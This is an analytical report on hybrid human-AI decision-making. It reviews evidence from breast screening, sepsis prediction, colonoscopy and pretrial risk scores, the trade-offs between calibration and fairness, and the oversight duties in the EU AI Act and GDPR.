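| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The software also cut the number of readings by 44.3% in interim results for the first 80,033 women, and by 44.2% over the whole trial. If every mammogram would otherwise have had two readings, roughly 12% must have gone to a second radiologist.

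Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but the confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. The trial is therefore good evidence that radiologists can do far less reading without a large increase in these cancers, but it only weakly supports the claim that the software reduces them.

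The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it needs careful interpretation. Screening with the software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would apparently not have appeared during the follow-up period. Some would have been found later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, and doctors call the detection of such cancers overdiagnosis. Detecting either kind raises the measured sensitivity. If all the extra cancers had been harmless and the number between screenings had not fallen, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 78%.

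An expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the more favourable view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. With the software, fewer invasive cancers also appeared between screenings (75 against 89). But the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so neither argument is conclusive.

Several features of the design probably helped. The score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but the radiologists made the diagnosis. They did not have to combine a probability with their own estimates, the step at which radiologists went wrong in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The score only had to rank mammograms well enough to direct the second readings. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so a woman with cancer who received a low score missed only the second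 reading. Biopsies soon after screening, or diagnoses in the next two years, could show which women had cancer.

The trial tested all of this as a package, so it can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the help in detecting cancers. It also can't show synergy, because no group had the software alone.

The trial also tested one version of the software. On Norwegian mammograms, a newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the version used in the trial. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings. The newer version looks better, but an update changes which women get a second reader. A clinic that installs it should check how many healthy women also score 10, since that determines the workload.

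Other programmes have kept both radiologists and added the software as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists judged each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's risk score was high enough, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. In GEMINI, a British study described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers reviewed the cases that only the software had flagged for recall. This arrangement keeps the first readings independent and can catch cancers that both readers missed, but it increases the readers' workload, whereas MASAI reduced it.

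### CoDoC and deferral to clinicians

Full deferral goes further than MASAI because the model decides some cases without a radiologist. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that learns which cases to hand over to a clinician. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023.

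CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and bases its deferral rule only on the model's confidence score. At each level of the score, it compares how often the clinicians and the model were right in past cases, counting ill and healthy people separately.

Suppose 100 women have a score just high enough for the model to recall them, and five have cancer. If clinicians would clear 60 of the 95 healthy women and miss one of the five cancers, deferring to them avoids 60 needless recalls but misses one cancer. The screening programme chooses how heavily to weigh each kind of error, and CoDoC defers wherever the clinicians' weighted errors total less than the model's. Few past cases share any one score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made a difference mainly when CoDoC had fewer than about 1,000 cases to learn from.

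Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, where two readers judge each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this whole process, it found as many cancers as the readers had and recalled 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48. It needed 0.7 readings per mammogram instead of 2.1. The headline result was a 25% cut in false positives, but the paper's specificities (96.1% for the readers and 96.9% with CoDoC) imply a cut closer to a fifth.

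CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more often for women over 70, on whom the model performed worse. In that group, CoDoC made up much of the model's shortfall but did not outperform the human reader.

The team also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records from Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false positives for three of them but could not improve on the two most accurate. To see whether a better rule could, the researchers fitted CoDoC to the test cases themselves and allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral. Even with this unfair advantage it gained almost nothing, so no rule based only on those products' confidence could have helped much. This fits the pooled experiments, in which people added least to the strongest models. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for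 a deferral system.

These tests replayed old decisions, so their results depend on the assumption that clinicians would read the deferred cases just as they had read them among ordinary ones. The experiment with galaxies gives some reason to doubt that. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical", and Dvijotham and colleagues called for prospective studies, which follow new patients.

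CoDoC does not appear to have had a prospective study. A later system of the same kind, for judging liver scarring, also has results only from test sets. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that the system cut the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92% on those sets. MASAI is the closest prospective evidence, but it does not show that any group of women can safely be screened without a radiologist.

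### The sepsis model

A sepsis model from Epic Systems is the standard example of a model that did worse at a new hospital than its developer reported. Epic, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own figures. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred (67%).

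About 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight of them to find one case. This figure overstates the benefit, because doctors had often recognised the sepsis themselves. Only 183 of the patients with alerts had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in good time, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert could have improved.

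The University of Michigan article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy to Epic's training data. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes alone, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way partly learns to recognise patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. When the Michigan team excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened, much of the model's apparent accuracy disappeared.

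The study also judged the model's calibration to be poor. Correcting it from a hospital's own records would not have improved the weak ranking.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would work well at another.

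In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients, and it performed better at every site.

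Alerts still burden staff. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 29, 35 and 37 at the other sites. At these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert only in Michigan. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or receive too many alerts. The differences don't prove miscalibration, since even calibrated models can need different thresholds for different mixes of patients. The model also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour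 and had no blood count, so the researchers left them out of the accuracy figures.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the second version saves lives.

### Skill without the software

Using software can also change how well people work without it. During a colonoscopy, detection software marks possible polyps on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the share found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

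Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that Polish endoscopists performed without the software before and after they began using it routinely in others. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the detection rate in these examinations fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study was observational, so the software may not be the cause. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and busier doctors may have found less. The patients examined without the software may also have differed between the two periods, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

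A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted the examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After removal |
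|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement with the software was statistically significant. Neither group was measurably better or worse afterwards than at the start. Six individuals got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

The trial is not a direct replication, because the Polish endoscopists were still using the software in other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. The Norwegian result is also imprecise. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues,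 which Pedersen and colleagues also discuss, found no decline in unassisted detection, but it ran for three years, long enough for gains from ordinary practice to hide a loss.

Doctors' unassisted detection matters even to a hospital that never plans to switch the software off, because it is one of the few direct measures of their ability to notice what the software misses. The case for keeping a doctor in the decision depends on that ability.

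### What a hospital can monitor

Monitoring after a system goes into use is less common than these results justify. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9% of healthcare models approved by the American regulator, the FDA, came with a plan for such monitoring.

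An example plan in *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, has the hospital review calibration every quarter, along with the AUROC for each group of patients. The hospital revalidates the model if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the condition's frequency shifts by more than 10%. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) instead proposes testing calibration after every new patient, which could reveal a sudden change sooner.

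Rare outcomes limit what any such monitoring schedule can detect. At the rate in the Swedish trial, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year can expect about 16 cancers between screenings, though the number could range from about 8 to 24 by chance alone. The last of these cancers may take two years to appear. Several clinics would have to pool their figures to notice a modest change, and pooling can hide a problem at one of them.

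These checks cover only the model. To monitor how doctors and the model perform together, a hospital also needs to know how often doctors override the recommendation and what happens to those patients. A fall in the override rate from 10% to 2% could mean that the model has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it. The hospital could find out which by having doctors judge a random sample of cases before they see the recommendation. This would also show whether their unaided skill has declined.

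Outcomes are hard to collect for some cases in which a doctor overrides the software. If she scans a patient for appendicitis against the software's advice, the scan soon shows whether she was right. If she declines a scan that the software proposed, the hospital learns of a missed appendicitis only if the patient comes back. Unless someone contacts those patients later, the hospital's records will make her decisions not to scan look better than they were.

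### When treatment changes the outcome

A model can appear inaccurate because doctors acted on its predictions and prevented the outcomes it predicted. Suppose that a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 20 of the other 900. Doctors treat all the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations. The hospital's records then show that 10% of flagged patients deteriorated, although 40% would have without the extra treatment. The model's sensitivity appears to be 33% (10 of 30), but it was actually 67% (40 of 60).

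The model's confidence values would also look far too high. If the hospital adjusted them to match its records, doctors would see 10% where they used to see 40%, and might stop giving the treatment that had lowered the recorded rate.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this bias in simulations. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its apparent sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms, and the apparent share of correct alerts about 65% too low. They propose a correction that amounts to

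true share of correct alerts = observed share + (outcomes prevented ÷ number of alerts).

In the example, this is 10% + 30/100 = 40%. Nobody can observe the 30 prevented outcomes, so the hospital has to estimate them from how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors have given it since the model was introduced. That estimate is sound only if the hospital has accounted for every other difference between treated and untreated patients, and it can't verify that it has. The method also assumes one prediction per patient or hospital visit, so it does not yet suit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

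The opposite bias can also affect sepsis models. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, which makes the patient more likely to be counted as a case and the alert more likely to look correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version was introduced, so the effect was probably small, but the first version had already been sending alerts for years.

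Mammography largely avoids both problems, because a biopsy can establish whether a woman has cancer before anyone treats her. For other conditions, the most direct solution is to hide the model's output for a random selection of patients and measure its accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues object that this could deprive patients of help once doctors rely on the model. The objection is weaker before launch, when the software can calculate scores that nobody sees. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts.

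## Field studies in courts and public agencies

A biopsy can show whether a woman has cancer regardless of what her radiologist decided, but if a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have returned to court or committed a crime if released. Child-welfare offices have a similar problem, because when staff decide not to investigate a report, harm to the child may never come to light.

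### Missing outcomes and disputed goals

Suppose a score puts 100 defendants at a 30% risk of rearrest. The judge releases 70 and keeps the other 30 in jail, and the police rearrest 14 of those released. That rate of 20% is below the predicted 30%, but the score could still be well calibrated, because the judge may have detained the defendants most likely to be rearrested. If 16 of the 30 would have been rearrested, the total would be 30 in 100, as predicted. The court's records show only that the rate would have been between 14% and 44% if all 100 had been released.

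Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Man and machine* also describes a second problem, which is that judges often have aims besides preventing crime. At sentencing they also consider punishment and deterrence. A 19-year-old may have a higher predicted risk than a 40-year-old with the same record, but a judge may consider him less to blame because of his youth. If she gives him a shorter sentence than the score suggests, she may have misjudged his risk or had another aim. The best studies therefore concern bail, where judges must often by law consider only whether the defendant will return to court and avoid committing new crimes.

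### What the judge sees

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used pretrial score. Its developers used 750,000 records of past defendants to find which facts about them were associated with misconduct, then gave nine factors whole-number weights. The factors cover age, criminal history and charges, and exclude race and gender. Adding up the points produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for committing a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula, which reflects the local court's resources and tolerance for risk, turns these into a recommendation.

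The judge therefore sees a score such as 4 out of 6 and a proposed decision, but no probability. *Man and machine* cites a review in which six pretrial tools, including the PSA, had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.73, so they rank defendants better than chance but far from perfectly. Very few validation studies report calibration, so there is little evidence on whether these tools meet the proposal's main condition.

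### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received PSA risk scores. *Man and machine* describes the study as the first randomised field trial of such scores in court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first hearings. The judge could release the defendant on a "signature bond", which requires no payment, or set cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go free.

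| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Agreed with the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Chose a signature bond when the PSA favoured cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Set cash bail when the PSA favoured a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The score made the judge agree with its recommendations slightly more often, but hardly changed how often the judge set cash bail.

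Ben-Michael and colleagues wanted to find out whether the score improved the judge's decisions, but nobody knows which of the people who received cash bail would have behaved well without it. Random assignment makes it possible to compare the judge's errors with and without the score despite this gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 600 who behave well and 150 who don't. With it, the judge releases 620 who behave well and 130 who don't. Because defendants were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases 20 more of them with the score, about 20 fewer receive unnecessary bail. The judge also releases 20 fewer people who behave badly, so total errors fall by about 40, although nobody knows how many unnecessary bail decisions there were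 in either group.

In the real data, the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, whether defendants were men or women, white or non-white. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, found signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky. The 2024 analysis is also interim, since it covers only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

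No defendants had their bail set by the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible results when comparing it with the judge. Even so, following the PSA every time would have led to clearly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

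How much this counts against the score depends on how bad each of the two errors is relative to the other. For violent crime, the judge alone was clearly better than the score alone if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit a violent crime. Many people would consider the violent crime at least ten times as bad, and under that weighting the data don't clearly favour either. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge set it in about 25%, so some of the score's extra errors may come from the threshold in the local formula rather than from poor predictions.

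### When judges overrule the score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) removed the effect of the threshold by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. They studied 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The 62 judges overruled the recommendation in 18% of all cases, and in over half of the cases where the recommendation was to detain.

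The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Among defendants with a risk score at or below some level, judges who release 80% might see 10% of those released misbehave, and judges who release 90% might see 12%. Since cases reach the judges more or less at random, the researchers can extend this trend and estimate that 14% would misbehave if all of these defendants were released. This estimate depends on the trend continuing. Without that assumption, the detained defendants might all have behaved well or all have misbehaved, so the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

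An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better if they had chosen at random whom to release against the recommendation.

The better and weaker judges had the same extra information, because every judge received a report with facts that the algorithm ignored, such as any warning from a pretrial officer. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, so conversation with the defendant explains little of the difference between the two groups. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the officers' warnings, which predicted more. They also detained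 more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic facts such as race.

A court would find it hard to use these findings to pick its best judges. The better and worse judges had similar politics and experience, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The study shows that knowing things the model doesn't is not enough, because a judge also has to know which facts matter.

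*Man and machine* describes an earlier simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The simulation suggests that following a machine-learning model instead could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Those gains assume that judges obey the model. *Man and machine* reports that the effects on bail and sentencing have been modest at most where judges have kept their discretion.

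### Kentucky's recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended against money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always complied. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the law, found that the actual increase was much smaller and faded over time.

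The law still changed some decisions, and Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used it to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Most judges knew the risk level before 2011, and the method of calculating it stayed the same. Only the recommendation was new, and it applied only below the cut-off for high risk. Albright compared how decisions changed on each side of that cut-off. For defendants just below it, the recommendation alone made judges 30% to 40% more likely to forgo money bail. This is consistent with Stevenson's result, because many defendants would have paid bail and gone free anyway.

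Judges also became more lenient, by about 15 percentage points, towards people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all. Judges could learn almost nothing new about such a person from a "low risk" label. Albright suggests that they became more lenient because, if a released defendant committed a crime, a judge who had followed the recommendation could share the blame with whoever designed it. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the recommendation came from a state law and some judges may simply have wanted to do what the legislature asked.

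Albright also found that judges departed from the same lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Prejudice or facts missing from the score could explain the gap.

Other studies suggest that judges use scores for more than prediction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, while misconduct rates hardly changed. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and concluded that they used scores strategically to handle competing pressures. Better calibration or a clearer display would not remove a judge's reason to use scores this way.

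Risk scores also seem to have lost influence in Virginia, where judges see them at sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. In a later version of the study, summarised in *Man and machine*, this influence declined over time, and judges departed from the recommendations partly according to defendants' age, job and marital status. Judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations implied. *Man and machine* treats the declining influence as evidence against automation bias in court. That seems right for these tools, though a judge who follows a recommendation to avoid blame is also relying on it for a poor reason.

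### Parole officers and child-welfare staff

Georgia uses a score from 1 to 10 to recommend how closely officers should supervise people on parole. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined 8,352 cases from 2013 to 2015 with scores near a cutoff between recommended supervision levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than recommended in 1,254 cases and lighter supervision in 941. The stricter choices reduced rearrests within three years, and the lighter ones had no significant effect.

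Assamidanov and Powell see this as a success for officers' judgement. Powell works for the agency that supervises parolees. The officers may well have noticed something, since the people they supervised more strictly than the score recommended had more violent convictions on average (0.49, against 0.29 where officers followed the score). But those people also received more supervision, which might have reduced rearrests for anyone. Crediting the officers' judgement would require evidence that extra supervision reduces rearrests less among people chosen at random. The comparison also assumes that parolees were assigned to officers at random. Officers chose stricter supervision less often for white parolees, who made up 35% of that group and 43% of those for whom officers followed the score.

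Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a clearer case of people correcting a model. Its child-welfare office uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that staff were less likely to follow scores affected by these errors. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020), the errors concerned families' earlier contact with child welfare, and staff could look up the correct history in the county's data systems.

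In Fok's terms, the staff had something they could check, because a worker who sees a low score and a file full of earlier reports has a reason to distrust the score without having to predict the child's future. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had extra facts, but they had to guess how much each one should change the risk estimate. Transparency about a model's inputs therefore seems most useful when the user can compare them with an independent record.

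The Allegheny result shows that staff resisted faulty scores, but not that this made children safer. Showing that would require knowing what happened to the children in cases that staff did not investigate. Investigations may also prevent harm, which distorts the records as treatment does in hospitals. A county may also have more records on families who use public clinics and benefits than on families who pay privately, so a model can underestimate the risk in families with few records. Staff can correct this only if they know which families the records cover poorly. Some evidence suggests that caseworkers' overrides reduce racial disparities in child welfare, the opposite of what happened in Kentucky.

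### Calibration and equal error rates

Racial disparity can arise even if everyone follows a perfectly calibrated score. Suppose a score rates people "high" or "low", and 60% of those rated high and 20% of those rated low would be rearrested if released. These rates hold in each of two groups of 100 people, so the score is calibrated within each group. The court detains everyone rated high.

| | Group A | Group B |
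|---|---|---|
| Rated high (would be rearrested) | 50 (30) | 20 (12) |
| Rated low (would be rearrested) | 50 (10) | 80 (16) |
| Overall rate of rearrest if released | 40% | 28% |
| Detained, among those who would not be rearrested | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| Released, among those who would be rearrested | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

A harmless person in group A is three times as likely to go to jail as a harmless person in group B. A defendant can fairly complain about this, but the score's developer can also fairly point out that a "high" rating means the same 60% risk in both groups.

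No adjustment can generally satisfy both. If b is a group's overall rate of rearrest (its base rate), simple counting gives

false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × sensitivity.

Here precision is the share of detained people who would have been rearrested, and sensitivity is the share detained among people who would have been rearrested. In group A, the false positive rate is (0.40/0.60) × (0.40/0.60) × 0.75 = 33%. If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a score that never wrongly labels anyone as high risk. Multicalibration, which requires calibration in many overlapping groups, doesn't remove the conflict.

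A court could equalise the false positive rates by detaining 20 of the 80 low-rated people in group B. Of those 20, 16 would not be rearrested, so the group's false positive rate would rise to 33%. But the court would then be jailing people in group B at a 20% risk of rearrest while releasing people in group A at the same risk. It would also still release 43% of those in group B who would be rearrested, compared with 25% in group A.

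The controversy over COMPAS, the tool at issue in *State v. Loomis*, made this conflict prominent. The choice of measure also affects how one reads the evidence. A review of 11 studies of pretrial tools, cited in *Man and machine*, found that the tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three studies found worse predictions for defendants of colour. Most of this research tested whether a given rating meant the same risk in each group. As the example shows, a tool can pass that test and still produce very unequal errors.

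The base rates may be misleading. Suppose two people each have a 40% chance of committing a crime, but police would catch the first 50% of the time and the second 25% of the time. Their chances of arrest are then 20% and 10%. A score calibrated to arrests would rate the first person as twice as risky, and more court data would not correct the error. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome because the court records who turns up.

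## What laws and official guidance require

Laws on hybrid decision systems usually require that a person be able to understand the model and overrule it. They are much vaguer about how reliable the model's outputs must be. The main European, American and Canadian texts require at most that someone test the system or state its average accuracy, and none requires the confidence value for a single patient or loan applicant to be calibrated.

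### The European Union's AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as scoring people's credit or predicting whether they will reoffend. Annex I covers products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which builds and supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the appendicitis example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

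Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, how that accuracy is measured, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also include the system's performance for particular groups and a description of the input data. A hospital could learn from such a description that the model ignores earlier operations, but the doctor will know only if the hospital passes this on.

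The requirement is weaker for explanations of individual outputs. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so this item does not require providers to build in explanations.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The provider must supply it in such a way that they can, "as appropriate and proportionate",

- understand its capacities and limits and watch for faults,
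- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse that output, and
- stop the system.

Having the legal power to override a recommendation doesn't ensure that a doctor will notice when she should use it. Participants in the heart-sounds experiment were free to contradict the model, but most of them didn't notice when its performance declined.

The list includes automation bias but not algorithm aversion, which was the larger problem in the ECG study. A hospital could therefore comply with this item while its clinicians still reject good advice.

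*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, a provider of medical software cannot control how many patients a doctor sees in an hour. Barot cites research in which people with very little time to decide followed the algorithm's suggestions closely. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them "the necessary support", but it sets no minimum time per case.

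It is also unclear how a regulator would recognise a failure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no settled standard for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer understands a system well enough. One possible test, which none of these articles requires, is to check whether overseers are right more often than wrong when they depart from the model.

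Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches, and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 1%. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will not err independently, so the real protection is smaller. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum work on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

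Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life. It repeats that the provider must declare this level and the measures used, but doesn't specify which measures. A provider could declare an AUROC of 0.85, and that figure would also be correct for the appendicitis model, even though a programming error had halved the probabilities it reported.

The deployer must monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose and at least six months. Six months may be enough for appendicitis, but a cancer that screening missed can take two years to appear, and a clinic that had kept its logs for only six months could not check what the software had shown. The logs also do not have to include the doctor's own first answer, which is needed to tell whether the model improved her decisions.

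### When these duties begin

None of the duties in Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for the products in Annex I. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
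| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic that bought diagnostic software in 2027 and never installed a major update might stay exempt from these rules indefinitely. Old versions can stay in use for a long time, as the first Epic sepsis model did after its replacement appeared.

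The amendment also softened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

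The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed a loophole in Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment. On a literal reading, a bank could avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software proposed. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

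The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It did not assess how carefully bank employees reviewed applications.

The Court's main reason was that the opposite answer would leave a gap. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't have the information. A company could then escape the rules by splitting the process between two firms.

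The judgment doesn't specify how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. If one bank refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 60, the score seems to count as a decision at the first bank, but it is doubtful whether it does at the second. SCHUFA could produce the scores for both banks in the same way and not know how either uses them.

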